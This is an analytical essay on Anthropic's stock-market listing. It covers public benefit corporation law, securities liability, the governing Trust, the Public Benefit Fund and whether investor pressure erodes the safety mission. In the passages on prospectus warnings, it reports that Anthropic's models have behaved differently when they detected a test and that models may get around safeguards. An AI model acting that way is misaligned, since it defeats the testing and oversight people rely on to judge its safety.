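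*Drakes Landing* shows how strong the protection is. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered to provide $20 million and convert the company's debts to them into shares. This would raise their holdings from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to the court's summary, quoted in *Delaware Chancery* (2026), a blog post for corporate lawyers. Other stockholders sued over the deal, although they accepted that the committee of directors who had assessed it was independent. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the court found that they had failed to overcome the safe harbour and dismissed the case with prejudice, so they can't bring the same claims again.

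Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) notes that this was the first written decision on how these duties apply when control of a public benefit corporation changes hands. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the court suggested a closer form of review, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might apply to such sales, but didn't define it because the safe harbour had already settled the case. A later court could use the idea to examine a board's reasons more closely, but it would have to preserve the protection that the legislature wrote into section 365(b).

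Shareholders who want more profit can use section 367 as easily as those who want more safety, and probably outnumber them. The safe harbour would make it hard for profit-seeking shareholders to force Anthropic to release a model sooner. If it were easier to sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, Anthropic's directors might face more pressure from investors than from anyone acting for the public.

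### Misleading investors about safety

Separately from Delaware's statute, federal securities law requires Anthropic to tell investors the truth about matters important to them, though it doesn't require the company to be safe. The Securities Act of 1933 gives buyers of newly issued shares their own right to sue, as the Delaware Court of Chancery explained in *Sciabacucchi v. Salzberg*. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers later statements, such as those in quarterly reports, interviews and blog posts.

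| Suit over | Who can sue | What they must show | Who gets any damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balance of interests | Holders of 2% or $2 million of shares | An uninformed, conflicted or plainly unreasonable decision | Usually the company |
| The prospectus | Buyers of shares sold under it | A false or misleading statement on an important matter | Those buyers |
| Later statements | Investors who traded while misled | The same, plus intent or recklessness and a resulting loss | Those investors |

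Buyers who sue Anthropic over the prospectus don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them, so a false claim about safety is riskiest there.

A claim has to be specific to be false in this sense. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's statement that it strives to help bring humanity "safely" into an era of transformative AI. A court would probably treat that as an aspiration that investors can't test. Google's motto "Don't Be Evil," which appeared in its 2004 prospectus, wasn't legally binding either.

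Other passages are easier to check. Gadinis recounts that Anthropic's founders wrote in the prospectus that the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". If internal emails showed that the real reason was a shortage of computing power, investors could argue that the founders had misled them. No such evidence has come to light. Anthropic also pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. That pledge would be false if Anthropic was secretly planning to sell advertisements when it made it, but not merely because Anthropic broke it later.

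The warnings in the prospectus protect Anthropic, because investors can't easily claim that the company hid a danger it described. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of them, including a warning about "existential risks to humanity". The company also disclosed that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it doesn't monitor every use of them, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. A warning gives the company less protection if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

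Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, playing down that willingness could matter more in court. Investors who lost money because Anthropic withheld a profitable model might complain that it hadn't prepared them for such a decision. Anthropic could point to the founders' letter, which describes a model it withheld, and to its legal duty to balance profit against other interests.

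Under the 1933 Act, a buyer can't recover any loss that comes from paying more than the offer price, which was $83. Someone who bought at $111.50 on the first morning and sold at $81.91 on November 24 lost $29.59 a share but could recover at most $1.09 of it under the Act. A buyer who paid $83 and still held the shares on December 3 had no loss to recover.

Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about the messaging company Slack. An ordinary lock-up makes this easy at first, because nobody can sell any other shares. But some Anthropic insiders could sell from the first day, and buyers on the exchange usually can't tell whose shares they received. Many of them may therefore have to rely on the 1934 Act and prove that Anthropic misled them knowingly or recklessly. Investors who bought directly from the banks can show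 that their shares came from the offering.

Such a suit could make Anthropic more careful about what it claims, but it would compensate investors only for losses on their shares. If a model injured many people, shareholders could recover money only if the share price fell, and the injured people would have to use other laws. Companies can reduce the risk of being sued by promising less, so the threat of lawsuits may lead Anthropic to make fewer specific commitments on safety.

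Gadinis thinks monitoring is the weakest part of Anthropic's safety system. In corporate scandals such as Enron, insiders knew about the failures long before outsiders did. Securities law can punish a company for hiding a failure, but usually only after someone else has discovered it.

### Where shareholders can sue

Investors can bring claims under the Securities Act of 1933 in state or federal court, but a company's charter can limit them to federal court. Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected such clauses in 2018, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in March 2020, according to Davis Polk's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds Exclusive Federal Forum Provisions for Securities Act Litigation Are Valid* (2020). A typical clause, quoted in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi*, treats anyone who buys the company's shares as having agreed to the limit.

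The law firm Winston & Strawn, in *Federal Forum Selection Provisions for Securities Act Claims Are Valid* (2020), urged companies going public to plan for clauses that send these claims to federal court, and Anthropic probably followed the usual practice of including one. Rijo lists the company's charter and bylaws as Exhibits 3.1 to 3.5 of the public S-1, but the main accounts of the filing don't mention whether they contain such a clause. It would affect where investors can sue, but not their grounds for suing. Delaware law doesn't allow a charter to bar shareholders from suing over directors' duties in the state's own courts.

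### Other listed public benefit corporations

Few public benefit corporations have listed shares, and all of them are much smaller than Anthropic. According to the Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic would become the most valuable company with this status. Ortutay gives the insurer Lemonade, the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software company Veeva Systems as examples. Veeva listed as an ordinary corporation in 2013 and changed its status in 2021, so its existing shareholders had to agree to give the board more freedom.

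Some lawsuits against public benefit corporations have relied on other laws instead of the balancing duty. Customers sued the egg producer Vital Farms in 2021 over its claims about how its hens live, and investors sued the shoe company Allbirds in 2023 over statements about its business, including in its IPO prospectus. The Vital Farms case is the closer parallel for Anthropic, because customers who pay for Claude could similarly argue that false claims about safety had misled them.

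These companies are weak evidence of how Anthropic will behave. None has had to choose between preventing a public danger and earning tens of billions of dollars in revenue, and none has an equivalent of Anthropic's Trust.

A company can also give up its public benefit status. Sections 361 to 368 set no special majority for doing so, so the ordinary rule for changing a charter applies unless the company's charter is stricter. The board must propose the change, and holders of a majority of the votes must approve it. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share could supply that majority, so the main obstacle would be the directors whom the Trust elects.

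### The Public Benefit Fund

Shortly before the listing, on October 18, Anthropic also announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which it would commit 5% of its shares for public causes if stockholders approved. The Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, equal to 5% of the 16.94 billion fully diluted shares before the IPO. Its shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price and $102 billion at the closing price on December 3.

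According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the Fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to particular groups of people. It could, for example, help workers if AI disrupts the labour market. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, for example, the board could make the first addition at $1.5 trillion but would not have to.

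Anthropic owns the whole Fund through a limited liability company. It chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. A charity's assets must stay in charitable use, and regulators can step in if its managers misuse them. The sole owner of an ordinary limited liability company can usually change the company's rules and replace its managers. Anthropic's board therefore has the final say over the shares, unless the Fund's agreement gives control to someone else.

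Eight days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the Fund's recipients and governance were still undecided. Anthropic has promised not to use the shares for lobbying or political giving, but its announcement named no outside body that could enforce this promise and set no deadline for giving the money away.

Anthropic has moved shares into the Fund, but this isn't yet a gift, because the shares stay within the company while Anthropic owns the Fund. Other shareholders bear the cost only when the Fund gives shares away or sells them to pay for donations. Intended recipients can't sue if Anthropic changes its plans. Shareholders could sue if the company had misled them about the Fund. They could also challenge the Fund's use under the balancing duty, though the directors would again have the safe harbour. The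 founders' personal pledges to give away most of their wealth are separate from the Fund.

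## Does stock-market scrutiny weaken or strengthen Anthropic's safety mission?

Stock-market scrutiny probably does both, and there is too little evidence yet to tell which effect is larger. The share price gives Anthropic's staff and founders a daily measure of what caution costs them, although most of the pressure to grow existed before the listing. The company must also publish more than before, and its executives face legal risk if they mislead investors about safety. The best-known argument that listed companies abandon their principles relies on takeovers, so it mostly doesn't apply to Anthropic. A newer argument about employees and suppliers who own shares is harder to answer.

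### How investors without votes can apply pressure

Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust, but they can sell their shares. If many of them sell because Anthropic has delayed a model, the share price falls. A lower price puts pressure on the company only if it hurts the people who run it or the people they depend on.

A fall in the share price would immediately hurt Anthropic's employees. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimated that 5,300 of them hold $232 billion of equity, an average of almost $44 million each, though early employees probably have far more and recent ones far less. A 10% fall would cost the average employee over $4 million on paper. Tallarita told NPR that stakes of this size could influence how staff approach decisions about safety.

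Employees were already rich on paper when Anthropic was private, and the listing lets them turn some of that wealth into cash. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. A researcher with a few million dollars in the bank can oppose a launch, or resign over it, without fearing the loss of a salary. Employees also push for caution. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher quit in September, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

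Anthropic will probably have to sell more shares, and buyers could refuse or insist on a lower price. The Irish Times predicted that the company would spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burned through billions. A lower price would do limited damage. To raise $50 billion at the December 3 price of $121.04, Anthropic would have to issue about 413 million shares, or 3.1% of those in existence. At $83, almost a third less, it would have to issue about 602 million, or 4.5%, which would dilute the other shareholders by only about 1.4 percentage points more. The founders' special share would keep its votes at any price. The pressure on Anthropic would be much stronger if investors stopped buying AI shares altogether, because it would then need money from suppliers and lenders on their terms.

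A low share price could also worry customers and lenders. A hospital group about to sign a five-year contract for Claude might wonder whether Anthropic would last that long, and a bank might charge more for a loan. This matters little while Anthropic has almost $250 billion in cash and most of its customers pay as they go. The revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding are unrelated to the stock market and put more direct commercial pressure on Anthropic.

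Quarterly results make the cost of a delay public. Suppose a new model would bring in $1 billion a month, and the safety team asks for two more months of tests. The delay would cost $2 billion, about 12% of third-quarter revenue, and Anthropic would miss the forecasts of any analyst who had counted on the launch. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed about 400 financial executives, and about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Safety tests resemble maintenance, because the company pays for them now and nobody sees the accidents they prevent. However, Anthropic's founders have less to fear from a bad quarter than most managers, since investors can't vote them out.

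The founders each own more than $20 billion of stock, so a lower price wouldn't change how they live. Their pledge to give away 80% of it reduces their selfish interest in the price, but doesn't make them indifferent to it. If all seven keep the pledge, they will give away about 1.34 billion shares, and a 10% fall from the December 3 price would cost their chosen causes about $16 billion. A founder who expects that money to save many lives has an unselfish reason to want a high share price. That motive may be harder to resist than greed because it feels like part of the mission.

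The trustees should be less affected by this problem, because Anthropic designed the Trust to limit their exposure to the company's financial results. The directors they choose may still face it if Anthropic, like many companies, pays them partly in shares. Ellen Aprill, a law professor who studies charities, raised a similar worry with Stokel-Walker about OpenAI, where many directors of the controlling foundation also sit on the board of the business. In that position, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

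### The amoral drift argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that listed companies tend to give up their social commitments even when most of their shareholders would like them kept. They called this "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, credits Tallarita with first applying the idea to AI companies, in 2023. The argument has five steps:

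1. Regulation can't make companies pay for all the harm they do, so preventing some of it depends on their own restraint.
2. Shareholders care about such harm only as far as they feel responsible for it.
3. If a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to run it in a more harmful way, each small shareholder knows that their own shares won't decide the outcome, so they sell.
4. Directors who want to keep control adopt the harmful but profitable strategy first, which leaves a bidder with nothing to improve.
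5. Even when there is no bidder, directors believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

Milton Friedman's reply to the first step was that companies should pursue profit and leave social problems to governments and to individuals, who can spend their own money on them. Hart and Zingales answered that preventing harm is often much cheaper than repairing it. For example, leaving coal in the ground costs less than scrubbing the pollution out of the air. Their answer is even stronger for AI, because nobody could repair the worst accidents. But it may be a better argument for strict laws than for relying on well-meaning companies. Tallarita wrote in 2023 that the government should "quickly recognize its inevitable role in AI safety".

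The claim about shareholders is too pessimistic about those who also own shares in other companies. A pension fund that owns a little of every large company loses money if criminals use Claude to attack the others, so it has a financial reason to want Anthropic to be careful. The fund might still prefer faster growth if it thought the risk was small or that a competitor would cause the same harm anyway.

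The steps about takeovers don't apply to Anthropic while the founders keep their special share, so the directors don't need to raise profits to keep a bidder away.

Anthropic also has a good answer to the last step, because its directors have a legal duty to balance profit against other interests. A Delaware court confirmed in July that this differs from the duty of directors at an ordinary company. But directors who have spent their careers at ordinary companies may still think of the share price first. Anthropic encouraged investors to expect this in 2024, when its general counsel assured them that the Trust's directors owed them the same duties as the other directors did.

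Hart and Zingales suggested three protections for a founder who wants to prevent drift: commitments in the charter, shares with unequal voting rights, and a board like a charitable foundation's. Anthropic has some version of all three, so if their theory is right, it should resist drift better than almost any other listed company.

### Employees and suppliers who own shares

The chapter in the Harvard Law Review argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Ordinary shareholders can sell their stock or sue, but they can't stop the company from working, as skilled employees and suppliers of computing power can. If the company also pays these employees and suppliers in shares, they become what the chapter calls "superstakeholders", with the same interest in profit as other shareholders and far more power to pursue it.

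Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023. The staff had been expecting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, but after the board fired Sam Altman, those investors began to pull out, and some considered valuing the shares at zero. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft promised them all jobs. Altman had once said that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, the company's work would be effectively paralysed. The board gave in within days. A sale to the investment firm Thrive Capital went ahead in February 2024, valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

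The chapter describes this account of people's motives as speculation. An independent review found that the board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the staff may not have thought they were choosing money over safety. But the episode shows that employees and a supplier can defeat a board that has the legal right to act.

OpenAI was a private company at the time, so such a revolt does not require a listing. A listing might even make one less likely. In 2023 the OpenAI staff's chance to sell their shares depended on a single deal, which the crisis threatened to destroy. Anthropic's staff can sell in batches on an exchange, to thousands of buyers. But they can also now watch the price fall within minutes of a board decision.

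Anthropic's employees also have votes that OpenAI's staff lacked. NPR reports that dissolving the Trust would require the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. This is stricter than requiring the support of four founders, because any one founder could block it. Tallarita's comments on the S-1 suggest that the employees' votes would matter most. In a fight over whether to hold back a very advanced model, he said, the founders and the employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". They would have a motive if a safety decision hurt profits, because it would lower the share price and give investors a reason to complain.

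The strongest reply is that Anthropic can now afford to rely less on paying staff in shares. Start-ups pay in shares mainly because they have little cash, and Anthropic has more cash than almost any company in the world. Salaried employees without shares tend to prefer a stable employer to a risky one. So far, though, Anthropic has kept giving its staff a lot of stock, probably because competitors do too.

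The chapter considers tying the number of shares employees receive to safety goals. But somebody would have to measure safety, and research on similar schemes for environmental and social goals found that executives almost always met their targets. The chapter suggests an outside referee like Anthropic's Trust. Even with a referee, such awards usually pay out after about three years, while harm from today's research might appear much later. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan of this kind.

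The chapter also discusses bonds that a company doesn't have to repay if it meets its social goals. Its main objection to these bonds was that private start-ups can't sell them to ordinary people who might accept a lower return for a good cause. The listing weakens that objection, since Anthropic can now raise money from the public.

### What the listing could add

Outsiders know little about how private AI companies run themselves. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know" how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to publish much. In March, Jia (2026) predicted in *The LLM Public Offering* that a single S-1 would reshape the governance of AI. That prediction was too optimistic if it meant that other companies would change how they behave, but Anthropic's filing did reveal its losses, computing contracts and the full text of the trust agreement.

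Anthropic must now publish audited accounts every year, and its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify each report. The accounts don't have to list safety spending separately, so they won't show whether Anthropic has cut it. The rule on cyberattacks may be more useful, because it gives a listed company four business days to report an attack once it decides that the attack is important to investors. If somebody stole one of Anthropic's best models, the public would probably find out much sooner than before the listing.

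Employees of listed companies also have legal protection against retaliation if they report that the company is deceiving its shareholders. This could protect a safety researcher who reported that Anthropic had published false test results. A researcher who thought a model was too dangerous, even though Anthropic had described it honestly, would need to rely on other laws.

Gadinis expects much of the new information to come from investors' questions. He told Ortutay that companies will answer them, partly because the law requires it and partly to win investors' trust. Investors ask mainly about what could affect their money, so they will want to know about a model that might bring lawsuits or scare off customers, but may not ask about a danger that would appear in ten years and affect every company equally.

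The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued before the filing that an S-1 would make Anthropic's warnings more meaningful. It said the company had benefited for five years from talking about extinction, with almost no downside, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign what they believed the risks were. This is partly right, because they can be sued for leaving out an important risk. But a company loses very little by including one. The warnings show that Anthropic and its lawyers thought the danger was serious enough to disclose, but they are little evidence of what the company would give up to avoid it.

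The money could help more than the disclosure. With $93.5 billion from the public, Anthropic depends less on its suppliers for funding and can refuse any offer that comes with bad conditions. It can also afford the $2 billion delay in the earlier example many times over. But it still needs its suppliers' computing power, and it could not quickly replace Google's or Amazon's data centres, however much cash it had.

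Investors might also correct mistakes made by the people who guard the mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, studied the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. They concluded that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. They thought this risk could explain why Anthropic had given a large majority of investors the power to get rid of the Trust. According to Fortune, only three companies have ever had guardians of this kind who could overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three companies are too few to support a general rule, but the Ben & Jerry's case is a fair warning that independence from investors doesn't guarantee good judgement. The listing has mostly removed outside investors' check on the Trust, so that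 check can't do much to improve Anthropic's safety now.

### What Anthropic told investors about the dangers

Anthropic warns in the prospectus that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies don't develop and deploy them responsibly. It also admits that its safeguards may be inadequate, it may fail to spot which abilities to restrict, and people or models may get around its limits. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said, "This is not an ordinary technology risk." *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) ranked the warnings among the most extreme in IPO history.

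Mowshowitz thought the same pages were too mild. He complained that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats misaligned models (ones that don't do what their makers intend) as an ordinary technical problem. He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible, so it plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

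The wording supports him. The sentence about existential risk refers to "AI systems" in general, not to Claude, and suggests that responsible companies can avoid the danger. Anthropic's researchers have been much blunter in public. But the law explains some of the difference. A prospectus is meant to give investors the important facts for deciding whether to buy, and its risk section covers whatever makes the investment speculative or risky. Investors don't need several pages on human extinction to price the shares.

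The law is a weaker excuse for not spelling out what safety might cost. Investors need to know whether a company will give up revenue for its principles, and Anthropic could easily have written that it might withhold its best model for a year. The founders' letter does describe one case in which the company held back a model and lost revenue. That is better evidence than a promise, but it concerns a past decision that Anthropic could afford.

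Two of Anthropic's plans matter more for safety than the warnings, and one is about slowing down. In September, Amodei called on AI companies to "pace" the development of their most advanced models. Mowshowitz reports that in the S-1, Anthropic commits to doing only one part of this on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The rest would have to apply across the industry. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, days after it filed its private draft. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the company suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown if competitors worldwide agreed to it and somebody could enforce it.

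This is a reasonable position if Anthropic stopping on its own would only give the lead to less careful companies. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which can keep growing while it waits for a condition that may never be met. Bloomberg noted that critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing them as dangerously good.

The other plan is to automate AI research. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", in which AI systems help build their successors, as the core of the business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a research group at Anthropic reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems, and that a typical engineer was producing about eight times as much code per day as in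 2024. The same report recommended that the world keep the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Anthropic has therefore told investors that its success depends on speeding up a process that it thinks the world may one day need to pause. If that happens, shareholders will reasonably object that they invested in a different plan.

The prospectus also doesn't make clear who would decide to hold back a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement that the board make that decision. OpenAI's arrangement is clearer, at least on paper. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, its foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets the company's own safety standards.

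*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists the Pentagon and Dario Amodei's own reputation among its political risks. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) names the president as a risk in its headline. These warnings matter for safety because the dispute with the Pentagon began when Anthropic refused to give the military unrestricted access to its models. Shareholders who lose money from such disputes may want the company to give way next time.

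### What happened at other companies

The best-known study of how a listing changes a company's research is Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015). Companies that list differ in other ways from those that don't, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Bernstein instead compared about 1,500 US companies that completed an IPO with about 300 that filed for one and then withdrew. Some withdrew because the Nasdaq fell in the two months after they filed, a fall unrelated to the quality of their research. He used these market movements to separate the effect of listing from those other differences.

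The companies that listed produced about as many patents as before, but the quality of those patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% compared with the companies that stayed private. Many of their best inventors left, and those who stayed did less important work. The listed companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology.

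The study covers IPOs from 1985 to 2003, mostly of companies far smaller than Anthropic, and patents are a poor measure of AI safety. The effect was also weaker where managers were harder to remove, as Anthropic's are. But the departures are still a concern, because thousands of Anthropic's employees have just become rich enough to retire. If the best safety researchers leave, the company could lose much of its ability to judge its own models without anyone deciding to care less about safety.

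Pollution may be a closer comparison, because it harms people outside the company. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) examined US greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. Independent private companies were less likely than listed ones to pollute and to receive penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency, but private companies backed by investment firms behaved no differently from listed ones. Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before its IPO, so it was much more like the investor-backed companies than the independent ones. If the same pattern holds for AI, the listing would change little, because the change would have come when Anthropic first took large sums from investors. The study can't prove that ownership caused the difference, since companies choose their owners and the groups may differ in other ways.

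Anthropic's history fits that explanation. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how the company loosened its safety policy as its valuation rose, and dropped a commitment to pause in February 2026, nine months before the IPO. But Jia notes that the Financial Times had reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had hired a law firm to help it prepare a listing, so the company may have been thinking about future shareholders when it changed the policy. Or it may simply have decided that a pause by one company would achieve nothing. It did keep another safety position that spring, before the sale, at what *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* calls "a real and continuing price."

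### What Anthropic's leaders have promised

Speaking at the Nasdaq on the first day of trading, Dario Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe and that people can still control them. According to NPR, he added that neither commercial nor political pressure would make the company give way. He also argued that the sale had improved Anthropic's finances and that this would strengthen its resolve to do the right thing.

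Amodei's promise sounds firmer than the S-1, in which Anthropic says it would slow down only together with the industry. The two are compatible if he meant that the company would delay a particular model until it passed its tests, but wouldn't slow its research in general. The promise is hard to check from outside because Anthropic decides how much testing is necessary. It would be easier to check if the company published each model's safety requirements in advance, along with any later changes to them.

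In his September essay, Amodei described Anthropic's approach as a "middle way" that would show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Commercial success is therefore part of Anthropic's safety strategy, which gives its leaders a good reason to want growth even without pressure from shareholders. This also makes drift from the safety mission harder to notice, because they could defend almost any profitable release by arguing that it keeps a careful company in the lead.

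Competition adds to the pressure whether or not a company is listed. In the week after Anthropic's IPO price was set, Sam Altman, whose company has delayed its own listing, described a "race dynamic in the fog of war", which he called bad. Sarah Kreps pointed to Chinese models that anyone can download and will probably answer dangerous questions. She asked whether American companies would rethink their restrictions if they lost customers to those models.

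By early December, Anthropic had been listed for just over two weeks and had not yet reported quarterly results as a public company. Its shares had fallen below the offer price and recovered, but no dispute over a model's release had become public. So far, then, the company has not had to give anything up to keep Amodei's promise.
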